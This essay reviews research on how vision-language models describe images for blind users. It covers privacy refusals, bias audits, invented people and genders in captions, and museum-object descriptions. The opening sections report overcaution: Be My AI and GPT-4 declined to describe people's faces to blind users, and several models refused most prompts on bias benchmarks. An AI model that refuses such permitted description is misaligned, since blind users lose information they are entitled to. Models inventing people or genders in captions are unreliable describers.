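In 2023, Be My AI declined to describe people in photos for many of its users. The feature ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and, according to OpenAI, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day by that September. On AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple devices, one man wrote that the app had declined to describe a beach photo of his wife more closely, citing her privacy. Another user called the uneven treatment of photos with people "discrimination". These are anecdotes, but Be My Eyes, the company behind the app, confirmed the problem in a statement to users, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023).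 It wrote that OpenAI's model might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. It stressed that users were asking for descriptions of faces, not names, and that without these descriptions blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos.

OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, a safety report on the model, acknowledges the same request from testers and cites privacy, the law and possible bias as reasons for caution. OpenAI reasoned that even a model equally accurate for all groups could harm some more than others, and trained the model to refuse most requests about sensitive traits. It called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and planned to make them more precise.

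The rules are now less strict. Be My Eyes states in its help page *Using Be My AI* that the feature can describe pictures with faces but can't identify the people or give "detailed information" about them. The page doesn't define that phrase, so users can't tell in advance whether it covers skin tone or age. In Illinois the app doesn't describe faces at all, because a state law restricts the use of face scans to identify people. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions are legal there, but it is wary of lawsuits like those that have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

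Anthropic tells developers that its model Claude will refuse to name people in images. This protects strangers from anyone who photographs them to find out who they are, but it also means blind users aren't told the names of public figures whom sighted people recognise at once. A ban on naming also doesn't settle whether a model should mention someone's gender or skin colour, which was the harder part of the conflict in 2021.

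### When the audited model gives no answer

Refusals also interfere with audits. Hirota, Boone and colleagues at NVIDIA sampled 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks for *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). The benchmarks included PAIRS, Fraser and Kiritchenko's set of parallel images. The prompts ask a model to infer something about a person in a picture, such as whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. People then checked how often each model gave no usable answer.

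| Model | PAIRS | ModScan | SBBench | VLA-gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 49% | 83% | 97% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61% | 63% | 80% | 71% |
| Gemma3-27B | 41% | 61% | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35% | 94% | 90% | 90% |

When GPT-5 refuses 97% of 300 prompts, only nine answers remain, which is too few to compare groups. Scoring the refusals doesn't help much either. Fraser and Kiritchenko score a refusal to choose between two jobs as 0, the same as no association with either job, so a model that refused every question would appear perfectly unbiased.

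Averaged over the four collections, GPT-5 refused 70% of the prompts, and the three open models refused between 67% and 77%. Hirota and colleagues present refusal as mainly a problem with proprietary models, but their results support that only for Claude.

The rates also reflect blind users' experience less well than they seem to. Hirota and colleagues count every answer they can't use toward these rates, including "Unsure". A model that answers "Unsure" about the deliberately ambiguous pictures in PAIRS hasn't withheld anything visible. Requests to describe a picture in detail, which are closer to what blind people ask for, mostly don't trigger refusals, as Hirota and colleagues note. The wording of the prompt matters too. Chen and colleagues told models that their study was about stereotypes and got usable answers to most of their forced-choice questions, including from GPT-5.

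### A photo of the user instead of a picture to describe

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by attaching a photo of a face, introducing it with "I've attached my photo", and then asking for something unrelated. They reason that an unbiased model should give statistically similar answers whatever the user looks like. The faces come from FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled with two genders and seven racial groups. When they compared men and women, they kept the mix of races and ages the same in both sets.

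There are three tasks:

- *Stories.* The model writes a short story about an imaginary person and states the character's job, education, field of study, family situation and personality, among other things. Each group has 500 photos.
- *Explanations.* The model explains 120 college-level terms, such as "entropy" or "fugue". A model judge then picks the explanation with the most technical language.
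- *Exam questions.* The model answers multiple-choice questions in six college subjects, and the team compares accuracy.

No model refused any of a sample of these requests. To score the answers, Hirota and colleagues use the *total variation distance*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a job such as nurse, let $p_a$ be the share of all stories about nurses that the model wrote for users in group $a$. With $K$ groups, equal treatment would give each group a share of $1/K$, so the distance is

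$$\text{TVD}=\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{K}\left|p_a-\frac1K\right|.$$

They divide this by its largest possible value, $1-1/K$, and multiply by 100. A score of 0 means the stories about nurses are spread evenly across the groups, and 100 means one group got all of them.

Here is an invented model that writes 500 stories for women and 500 for men:

| Character's job | Stories for women | Stories for men | Women's share | TVD | Score |
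|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60 | 20 | 75% | 0.25 | 50 |
| Mechanic | 5 | 15 | 25% | 0.25 | 50 |
| Teacher | 66 | 54 | 55% | 0.05 | 10 |

For nurses, the sum is |0.75 − 0.5| + |0.25 − 0.5| = 0.5. Half of that is 0.25, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.5, or a score of 50. The average for the three jobs is 36.7. The measure ignores direction, so swapping women and men in the stories about mechanics and nurses would not change the score. It also gives the 20 stories about mechanics as much weight as the 120 about teachers.

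This equal weighting is a problem with rare jobs, because a job that occurs in only one story always scores 100. If a model ignored the photos, a job that occurred in ten stories would still score about 25 on average, and one that occurred in 100 stories about 8. The formula doesn't correct for this, so even an unbiased model is unlikely to score 0.

### Results for 20 models

The team tested 16 open models and four proprietary ones, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the scores for some of them.

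| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Exam questions, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

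With two groups, a score of 14.5 corresponds to a 57/43 split and 48.0 to a 74/26 split. The jobs alone were more skewed. InternVL3.5-14B scored 71.7 on them, equivalent to one gender getting 86% of the stories about a typical job. GPT-4o tended to make men software developers or mechanics and women nurses in its stories.

Some of GPT-5's score of 14.5 could be due to chance. A model that ignored the photos would score about that much if a typical item occurred in 30 stories. The scores for family situation are more reliable, because there are only three options (single, married and single parent), each likely to occur often. GPT-5 scored 11.5 on family situation and InternVL3.5-14B scored 37.5, so both models probably respond to the user's gender, and the large difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance. The racial scores are harder to trust, because all 20 models scored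 between 17 and 28 and chance contributes more when there are seven groups.

Evidence from the explanations is weak for most models. With 20 terms and 100 photos for each gender, each subject has about 2,000 comparisons, and random choices would give a score near 2. Fifteen of the 20 models scored below 4. A few showed a clear effect, such as InternVL3-14B, whose score of 27.7 in physics amounts to a 64/36 split. The paper also reports that men got the more technical explanation 90% of the time in computer science, but no model's overall score in that subject exceeds 17.5, a 59/41 split, so the 90% figure probably describes selected terms.

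The differences on the exam questions are tiny. If a model answers about 90% of the questions correctly, GPT-5's score of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of about one percentage point.

The proprietary models averaged 19.0 on the stories across gender and race, compared with 29.3 for the open models, although GPT-4o had a higher gender score than three of the open models. Hirota and colleagues suggest that companies reduce bias by monitoring and correcting their models after release. However, they have no data on monitoring, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on gender than its predecessor.

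The team told one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not to judge people by physical characteristics, and its gender score on the stories fell only from 27.3 to 25.2. But when Panda and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to their prompts about disability, most of the unsupported inferences disappeared. Their instruction told the models how to write the description, whereas a general appeal to fairness doesn't tell a model what to change in a story.

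### Personalisation, and what the test no longer measures

Someone who attaches a photo before asking for a story may well expect the model to use it, so adapting to the user could be seen as helpful. Hirota and colleagues reply that a face doesn't show what a person knows or likes, so a model that adapts to it has to rely on stereotypes. They do allow a model to give the character the user's gender, and don't count that in the score.

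For the explanations, I think this reply mostly succeeds.

A photo of a woman is no evidence of how much physics she knows, and a simpler explanation may leave her worse off. The case isn't clear-cut, because the prompt includes the phrase "so that I can understand it", which gives the model some reason to guess what the reader knows. Hirota and colleagues left age out of the study for a similar reason, since it is sensible to simplify an explanation for a child.

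The reply is weaker for the stories. Suppose a model always gives the character the user's gender, which the rules permit, and 90% of the nurses in its stories are women, whoever asks. Women then receive 90% of the stories about nurses, and "nurse" scores 80, although the model has assumed nothing about the user beyond gender. The score still reflects a stereotype, but one about nurses in fiction. Comparing only stories whose characters have the same gender would separate the two effects.

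More seriously, the test no longer involves describing anyone. Hirota and colleagues found that a model's bias on one of their tasks hardly predicted its bias on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. If bias in stories doesn't predict bias in explanations, there is little reason to expect it to predict bias in descriptions of photographs. Much of the effect may not depend on vision. A text-only relative of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given the user's gender in words, scored 21.4 on the stories, compared with 27.3 for the version given a photo.

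Auditors can still ask for descriptions, since models rarely refuse a plain request. Hirota and colleagues object that such descriptions change with the background, and they show that the stories they use change much less. But a description should change when the background does, and auditors can keep using descriptions if they compare paired images with nearly the same background. Such an audit could also count refusals separately for each group, because an app that described white people's faces but declined to describe Black people's would be biased even if all its descriptions were accurate.

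## People and genders the model adds when the picture does not show them

Models sometimes describe people who aren't in the picture. For a photograph of a pineapple and a drink on a table by the sea, with nobody in sight, the open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote that "a person is enjoying a tropical drink by the ocean". *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) calls this *unwarranted person attribution*. Across the 22 open vision-language models it tested, 48.8% of captions for scenes without people mentioned a person, compared with 12.5% of human-written captions for the same images.

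### Scenes with nobody in them

The images come from an earlier study by the same group. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) investigated which things in a scene matter most to a description. They took 307 photographs of complex scenes and used Google's image editor Nano Banana 2 to make 1,306 copies, each with one object or person removed. Fourteen people checked the removals. Another 227 people then wrote one-sentence captions, about ten per image, and none of them saw two versions of the same scene.

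Removing a person from the picture affected the models' captions less than the humans'. Wen and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models left out people who were in the picture or added people who weren't. The new study suggests that the models add people, since they mention visible people about as often as humans do.

Nobody is visible in 664 of the 1,613 images, according to the study's labels. In 102 of these, the editor had removed the only person. The other 562 are versions of 105 photographs that never had anyone in them, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. The models mentioned a person in about 50% of the images that never had one and about 41% of those with the person removed, so traces of a removed person can't explain the result. Humans did so in 12% and 15%, respectively.

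The prompt is a more serious concern because it asked for a "best guess of what might be happening", which encourages speculation. But the humans had the same instruction and speculated much less. Qwen3.5-9B also mentioned a person for 58% of these images when the prompt was just "Describe this image", compared with 65% for the original prompt. There are no human captions for the plainer prompt, so the size of the gap between the model and humans is unknown for that prompt.

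Some mentions of people are harmless, such as "a bench for people to sit on", which does not claim that anyone is in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected such phrases from the captions of five models. CHAIR, a standard measure that checks the objects named in a caption against a list of what the image contains, counted about half of them as errors. Madinei and colleagues therefore had a language model separate captions that assert a person's presence from those that only imply a person, such as "ready for guests". Humans asserted an absent person in 6.5% of their captions, and the models did so in about 34%. The gap is wider in relative terms without the harmless phrases, so they don't explain it.

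The models added people most often to scenes containing things people use. Among scenes that never had a person, they mentioned a person in 73% of scenes with tools, 64% with electronic devices and 58% with tableware, but only 23% with animals. Humans mentioned a person in about 13% of scenes, whatever the objects were. Removing one usable object from a scene lowered the models' rate by only 3.4 percentage points on average, presumably because the other objects still suggested an activity.

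The wording fits this explanation. When a model mentioned a person and most humans didn't, the person was the subject of an action in 89% of cases, as in "someone is preparing" a meal. Humans more often wrote phrases like "a child's room". The most typical human caption mentioned a person for only 39 of the 664 images. In 16 of those, the labels had missed a visible person or body part, such as a hand around a cup. In another 11, the image showed a depiction of a person, such as a figurine, or the caption used a person word in the name of something else. In nine, the writer inferred an owner or user from belongings or traces, and the last three were word-search errors.

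The newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon also each mentioned a person in more than half of the scenes without people. GPT-5 agreed with human captions less than GPT-4o did, and GPT-6 Astra agreed even less. Madinei and colleagues suggest that newer models may have trained on more first-person video, but they did not test this.

### Measuring agreement with human captions

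A model could match the human rate of 12.5% and still mention people in the wrong images. Madinei and colleagues therefore compare each caption with the human captions of the same image. Let $m$ be 1 if the model's caption mentions a person and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h$ be the share of the human captions that mention one. Now draw one human caption at random. If the model mentioned a person, the human caption agrees with probability $h$. If the model didn't, the human caption agrees with probability $1-h$. A single formula covers both cases:

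$$a = m\,h+(1-m)(1-h).$$

If one in eight human captions of an image mentions a person ($h=0.125$), a model that mentions a person scores $1\times0.125+0\times0.875=0.125$, and a model that doesn't scores $0\times0.125+1\times0.875=0.875$.

The study averages these scores separately over the 664 images without people and the 949 with people. The average $h$ is 0.125 for the first group and 0.931 for the second. A model that never mentions anyone therefore gets a high score on images without people ($1-0.125$, or 87.5%) but only $1-0.931$, or 6.9%, on images with people.

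| Captions | Agreement, images without people | Agreement, images with people |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention a person | 87.5% | 6.9% |
| Always mention a person | 12.5% | 93.1% |
| One human against the others | 82.8% | 93.1% |
| 22 open models | 55.3% | 94.6% |
| The same models after retraining | 84.7% | 94.6% |

On images without people, a captioner that never mentions anyone scores higher than humans do, because humans don't always agree with one another. If $h$ were 0.125 for every image, two randomly chosen human captions would agree $0.125^2+0.875^2$, or 78%, of the time. The actual rate of agreement is higher because human captioners' mentions of people are concentrated in certain images.

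After retraining, 18 of the 22 models matched or exceeded the human score on images without people. A model could score even higher on these images by never mentioning people, but agreement on images with people did not fall, which makes the result convincing. When the retrained models still mention people, they also tend to do so in the same images as the humans. If those mentions had been distributed at random, the models would have scored about 80% instead of 84.7%.

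### Human preferences and retraining

Madinei and colleagues tested whether people like captions that add people to make a scene livelier. They showed 46 participants an image with two captions of equal length, one by a human and one by the model Qwen3-VL-8B, and asked which described the image better. For scenes without people, participants chose the model's caption 34.5% of the time when neither caption mentioned a person, and 20.2% of the time when only the model's did.

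They objected mainly to false claims. They chose the model's caption 16.1% of the time when it asserted that a person was there and 32.9% of the time when it only implied one, almost as often as when neither caption mentioned anyone. This comparison is imperfect because the captions with and without people describe different images and may differ in other ways, such as vagueness.

Vision-language models gave the same verdict more strongly when they acted as judges, although they write such captions themselves. The researchers used this to build training data called NOBODY:

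1. Eight models captioned photographs without people.
2. Whenever a caption mentioned a person, the same model wrote another with the added instruction "Do not mention any people."
3. The model then judged its own two captions twice, with their order reversed the second time. If it preferred the version without a person both times, the pair could enter the collection.

The collection also includes photographs of people, and for most of these the preferred caption is the one that mentions them, so that models don't learn to leave people out of every caption. The researchers trained all 22 models on the 5,844 pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred caption in each pair more probable relative to the other.

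Training on the data reduced mentions of absent people from 46.4% to 10.4% in the 14 models that had no part in building it. Across all 22 models, mentions of visible people fell by only 1.2 points. Telling Qwen3.5-9B not to mention people unless they were visible reduced its mentions of absent people from 64.8% to 45.2%, while training reduced them to 10.1%. The same model hardly changed after training on any of nine existing preference datasets, many of which were meant to reduce invented content.

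The models' own judgments contributed less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. When the researchers skipped the judging and, for scenes without people, always marked the caption that mentioned no person as better, the rates for two test models still fell to about 13%.

Retraining also made the models less likely to mention people who were in the picture. In the 16 images where the labels had missed a visible person or body part, the models' mentions of a person fell from 96% to 85%. Those images come from only six scenes, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop suggests that training models not to add people can make them leave out people who are there. People whose bodies are mostly outside the frame are probably the most likely to be left out.

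In a follow-up study, 20 participants compared Qwen3-VL-8B's captions before and after retraining, and all of them preferred the new captions overall. They also preferred the new captions for images with people, so removing invented people can't be the only improvement. The retrained captions may also be more concrete. For the table by the sea, Qwen3.5-9B now mentioned the pineapple, the drink and the view.

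### Faceless workers

About four out of five captions that add a person first refer to them as "person" or "someone". These captions distort the scene, but they don't portray one social group worse than another. Gender becomes an issue when someone is visible but the picture doesn't show whether they are a man or a woman.

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested whether models add a gender that the picture does not show. For each of 15 occupations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 60 images of a worker with no visible face, and one annotator discarded any image with visible signs of gender. Four open models then described what the person was doing. Three of them almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male.

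The researchers next asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table compares some of the answers with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Qwen2-VL: "male" | Qwen2.5-VL: "male" | LLaVA: "male" | InternVL2.5: "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
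| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

A model that knows only the occupation will be right most often if it always answers "male" for firefighters, so the firefighter results are not evidence of bias. By the same reasoning, it should always answer "female" for hairdressers, but all four models almost always answered "male". The hairdresser answers also skew strongly male when compared with an equal split between men and women. No model answered mostly "female" for any occupation with a male majority.

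Forced answers exaggerate weak leanings, as they did in Chen and colleagues' comparisons of edited faces, so the results show which way the default leans more clearly than how strongly.

The pictures may also be less ambiguous than intended, because an image generator can have its own gender defaults. For example, a faceless hairdresser with broad shoulders may look male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated part of the test on real photographs and got similar answers, but only for construction workers and a group of nurses and doctors, with ten images per condition.

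### Evidence from inside the model

The word "suppress" in the title refers to the models' internal processing. Every layer of the network changes the vectors that stand for the image patches. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare these vectors with those of gendered words, such as "mother" and "husband". For each patch they find the $k=20$ closest words and compute

$$\text{LALS}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i,$$

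where $g_i$ is $+1$ for a female word and $-1$ for a male one. If 13 of the 20 words are female, the patch scores $(13-7)/20=0.3$. The score for an image is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest leaning in either direction.

For firefighters, the score leaned male throughout the network. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers and then dropped sharply towards the end, sometimes to the male side. The models' combined answers for these three jobs were mostly "male". A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder drop, which suggests that the pattern existed before developers trained the model to answer users.

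The score reflects information that affects the answer. When the researchers removed a gender-related component from the image vectors in a middle layer of Qwen2-VL, the share of nurses the model labeled female fell from 65% to 30%, or from 13 to 6 of 20 images. In a separate test on three occupations, adding a female component raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

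These tests don't show that the later layers suppress anything. The model writes its answer from the text part of the sequence, so it may copy the information it needs out of the image patches before the last layers. A later drop in the patches' score would then have no effect on the answer. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that adding the female component in the late layers did not change the answers, though they warn that the same addition is proportionally weaker there because the vectors are larger. The score may also be inaccurate in some layers, since the researchers did not separately test the method it uses to compare image vectors with words.

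There is better evidence that the internal score changes with clothing colour. A pink hat roughly halved the male leaning for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female leaning for nurses compared with blue scrubs.

### Fashion photographs described in Spanish

In *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025) studied what chat assistants write when nobody asks about gender. They gave 50 fashion photographs, half of men and half of women, to ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok and collected two Spanish descriptions of each photograph from each assistant. ChatGPT and Grok mentioned a gender in at least one description for 90% of the photographs, and Copilot did so for 50%.

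The researchers told ChatGPT and Grok to describe "the person", but told Copilot to describe "the man or woman" because its descriptions were always gender-neutral with the first wording. Copilot's 50% therefore overstates how often it assigns a gender unprompted.

The study describes its images as "prompted without gender cues", but this is true of the prompts given to ChatGPT and Grok, not of most of the photographs. In 43 of the 50 photographs, the person's clothes, hair or accessories matched the stereotype for their gender. The conclusion that Grok assigns gender even when the cues are unclear rests largely on three photographs without stereotyped cues. Grok and ChatGPT gave the gender recorded in the dataset for all three, so they may have used clues in the people's faces or bodies. Both assistants stayed neutral on three of the four photographs where the clothes contradicted the stereotype.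 These results are good evidence that the assistants readily mention a gender they think they can see, but very weak evidence that they add one the picture does not show.

### When human captions are a poor standard

Agreement with human captions works fairly well as a standard for scenes without people because we can check whether a person mentioned in a caption is in the picture. When the typical human caption mentioned a person, the image usually gave some reason to. The preference study also supports the human habit of leaving absent people out. Even so, the human rate isn't an ideal target. If a blind user hears that someone is sitting at a table and nobody is, the description is wrong even if one person in eight would have written it. The retrained models falsely asserted a person in 3.4% of their captions, about half the human rate of 6.5%, and raising their rate to match would make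 the captions worse.

For gender, the same measure could reward a bias. *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, a psychology study, found that people saw adult figures without gender cues as male more often than female, and rarely chose "I don't know" when they could. Earlier research had similarly found that people more readily took male sexual characteristics as the sign of a man than female ones as the sign of a woman. *Male recognition bias in sex assignment based on visual stimuli* (Federici, Lepri and colleagues, 2022) set out to replicate that research with 1,706 young adults.

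Suppose 80% of human captions call a hairdresser whose face is hidden "he" and the rest use neutral words. If $m$ and $h$ now stand for the use of "he", a model that writes "he" scores 0.8 and one that writes "the hairdresser" scores 0.2, although the neutral caption is the only one the picture supports. Human captions also reflect reporting bias, so a model can score higher on agreement by leaving out what people usually leave out.

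When a picture leaves a person's gender unclear, it is better to judge a model's answer against the picture than against human answers, and to count any stated gender as an unsupported addition. Human answers are still a useful comparison because they show whether a model exaggerates a human habit or only repeats it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that the models exaggerate the human tendency to assume people are male, but they report no human guesses for the same images. Without those, nobody can tell whether people would have called the faceless hairdressers male less often than the models did.

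## Museum objects described and redrawn: testing what a description loses

Anyone can spot an invented person in a caption by looking at the picture, but omissions are harder to check because nobody has a complete list of what a picture contains. Auditors can look for omissions by giving the description to an image generator and comparing the new picture with the original. If a description of a vase doesn't mention its handles, the generator may draw a vase without any.

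In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York (the Met) and the J. Paul Getty Museum in Los Angeles to test whether models describe the particular object or only its type. For example, a model describing a Chinese landscape album can mention the trees and rocks in the foreground, or it can discuss scholarly painting traditions in words that would fit thousands of other albums.

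### How the test works

The objects are ceramics, metalwork, paintings and sculptures from the Americas, the ancient Mediterranean, East Asia and Europe. There are about 25 for each combination of type and region, except that East Asian sculpture is missing. Each object goes through four steps:

1. *Describer.* A vision-language model receives photographs of the object and data from the museum's catalogue, and writes a short museum-style description in English. Five models did this for all 374 objects, which gave 1,870 descriptions. Curators' own descriptions were available for 230 of the objects.
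2. *Generator.* An image generator from OpenAI draws the object from the unedited description alone, in the style of a catalogue photograph.
3. *Recogniser.* GPT-4.1-mini, a small vision-language model, sees only the new picture and names the culture the object comes from. It never sees the description, so it can't copy the word "Japanese" from it.
4. *Judge.* A language model decides whether that answer agrees with the culture in the museum's records.

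The recogniser also makes mistakes with real photographs, so as a control, Jiang and colleagues gave it the original photograph of every object with the same instructions. In the table, "kept" means it named the right culture for both pictures, "lost" means it did so only for the photograph, and "gained" means it did so only for the reconstruction.

| Describer | Kept | Lost | Gained | Neither | Right for reconstructions |
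|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 6.7% | 13.6% | 34.2% | 59.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 7.8% | 13.4% | 34.5% | 57.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2% | 7.0% | 10.7% | 37.2% | 55.88% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 42.8% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 35.8% | 54.81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 38.5% | 54.55% |

The recogniser was right for 52.14% of the photographs, so it did better with the reconstructions of every describer. If $G$ objects gain their culture, $L$ lose it and $n$ is the number of objects, the change is

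$$\Delta=\frac{G-L}{n}.$$

For GPT-4.1-mini this is (51 − 25)/374, or 6.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The results are therefore good evidence that redrawing an object from its description doesn't make its culture harder to recognise, and weaker evidence that redrawing makes the culture easier to recognise. GPT-4.1-mini was both the best describer and the recogniser, and a model may be better at recognising pictures based on the cues it tends to write about.

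The choice of models that wrote the descriptions also limits the results. Jiang and colleagues started with 15 models and kept those that had more than 90% of their descriptions pass an automatic check of grammar, coherence and completeness. They excluded GPT-5.4 because only 74% of its descriptions passed. All five remaining models date from 2025, and most are small or fast versions.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse description

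Suppose a Japanese lacquer box is plain black, and the recogniser can't tell from the photograph where it was made. A model describes it as a Japanese box that reflects a refined love of nature. The generator adds cranes and cherry blossom, and the recogniser answers "Japanese". The culture score rises, although the new picture shows a stereotype of a Japanese box and not the box in the museum. A description that said only "a plain black box" would have been more faithful and would have scored nothing. (Software that rewrites prompts can have a similar effect, as when it put more Union Jacks into pictures of Britain in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026).)

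One of the real objects is a set of Chinese stone panels. According to the account Jiang and colleagues rely on, the makers chose slabs whose natural patterns looked like landscapes, then cut and mounted them. The model's description calls the landscapes ink paintings on stone in the tradition of China's scholar-painters. A picture drawn from this text would probably look Chinese and count as a success, although the description is wrong about how the panels were made. In another case, the description says a figure faces the viewer, though human readers saw it from behind. The seven case studies illustrate these errors but are too few to show how common they are.

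Some of the gains in score may come from correct labels in the catalogue data rather than from stereotyping. The 374 objects come from a set of 750, and for 328 of those 750 the data given to the describers included the object's culture. A model that reads "Japan" in the data can write "Japanese", and the generator will draw accordingly. The recogniser gets no such help with the photographs. To tell whether the generator turned a correct label into a stereotype, the pictures themselves have to be compared.

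Jiang and colleagues don't compare objects with and without this information, but their figures allow a rough check. Exactly 328 of the 750 objects came from the Met, so the Getty's objects probably lacked the culture entry, and the curators' descriptions seem to come mostly from the Getty. Averaged over the five models, the gain was 2.4 points for the 230 objects with a curator's description and 7.2 points for the other 144. This fits the idea that the catalogue data helped, but the 144 objects are all American or East Asian, so the difference could also be due to region.

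The instructions also matter because they told the models to put cultural significance first and visual form last, although they required at least one detail specific to the object. Models that described the type of object and neglected the handles were partly following instructions, like the models that speculated about disabilities when the prompt mentioned one. A useful control would be to ask for a description that lets a stranger pick the object out from a shelf of similar ones.

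### Recognising the particular object

Jiang and colleagues also asked the recogniser whether it could identify the specific museum object in each picture. It answered yes for 10 of the 374 photographs (2.67%) and 9 of the 1,821 reconstructions (0.49%). They checked these answers against the museums' catalogues and could confirm three for the photographs and one for the reconstructions.

They conclude that the descriptions preserve the culture an object comes from but not the specific object. This may well be true, but the test is weak evidence for it, because the recogniser failed to identify 97% of the objects even from their photographs. The test mostly measures whether an object is famous, so a perfect copy of an obscure bowl would fail it.

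A better test would show the recogniser a reconstruction next to photographs of ten similar bowls, including the right one, and ask which bowl had been described. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and a higher score would show that some distinguishing details had survived.

The descriptions themselves were somewhat easier to identify. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was given each one without a picture and reported recognizing the object for 33% of the curators' texts, compared with 8–13% of the models' texts about the same objects. Most of the reported identifications from curators' texts could not be confirmed. Counting only confirmed ones, the rates fall to 9.6% for curators' texts and 4–7% for models' texts. Museums publish such texts online, so some may have been in GPT-6.1 Sol's training data.

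### Models compared with curators

For the 230 objects with both curator and model descriptions, reconstructions from the curators' texts lost the culture of 11.7% of the objects and gained it for 10.9%. Reconstructions from the models' descriptions lost it for 9.1–11.7% and gained it for 10.9–15.2%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that models add more of what is typical of a culture than curators do.

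The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4.1-mini had the most gains, with 35 objects, compared with 25 each for the curators and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the net changes on these 230 objects, for curators or models, is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Curators also write for a different purpose. Visitors usually read a museum text with the object or its photograph in front of them, so the text can explain who commissioned a vase without mentioning that it has two handles. Curators' texts are therefore a poor standard for visual completeness, and similar loss rates do not mean that the models describe objects as well as curators do.

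### American and East Asian objects

The largest differences in the study are between regions. The table combines the reconstructions from all five models.

| Region | Right for photographs | Right for reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 56.0% | 61.2% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 52.7% |
| Americas | 25.0% | 32.8% |

The gap between East Asia and the Americas is 55.0 points for the photographs and 53.6 for the reconstructions. Since the gap was there before any model had described the objects, it is not evidence that models neglect the Americas.

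The museums' labels probably explain much of it. They record 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as "American" and one as Mexican. Much American work follows European styles, so a recogniser can identify the style correctly and still get the recorded culture wrong. In one example, two descriptions call an object American, but the recogniser classifies one of the reconstructions as European Rococo. With only one Mexican object, the sample also provides almost no evidence about Latin American art.

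A description can add information. For American paintings, the recogniser was right for 16% of the photographs and 28–44% of the reconstructions. A portrait that could be English or American becomes easier to identify once a description has called it American and a generator has drawn an image to match.

### Separating the describer from the generator

A reconstruction can differ from the original because the description was wrong, because it was silent and the generator guessed, or because the generator ignored it. Jiang and colleagues give an example of each of the first two from an earlier trial with 12 Getty descriptions, and a third that involves an addition by the generator:

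- The description of a wall light mentions a classical mask and symmetrical arms, but the real one has animal heads and asymmetrical branches. The describer made this mistake.
- A portrait on a jar faces the wrong way in the reconstruction. The description doesn't say which way it faces, so the generator had to choose.
- The reconstruction of some vases includes lids that the photograph doesn't show. The generator filled these in.

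Reading the description next to both pictures is enough to tell such cases apart, but nobody did this for the main set of objects. The control on original photographs shows how often the recogniser fails with a real object, but it can't separate the effects of the describer and the generator because it bypasses both. The curators' texts help a little because they went through the same generator. The recogniser was right for 52.2% of the reconstructions from these texts and 53.0% of the photographs, so the generator doesn't seem to make every object more typical regardless of the text.

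The results also depend on chance, because the generator drew only one picture per description and a second picture from the same text could have led to a different answer. The answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse for between 16% and 21% of the objects, and some of those changes were probably due to chance.

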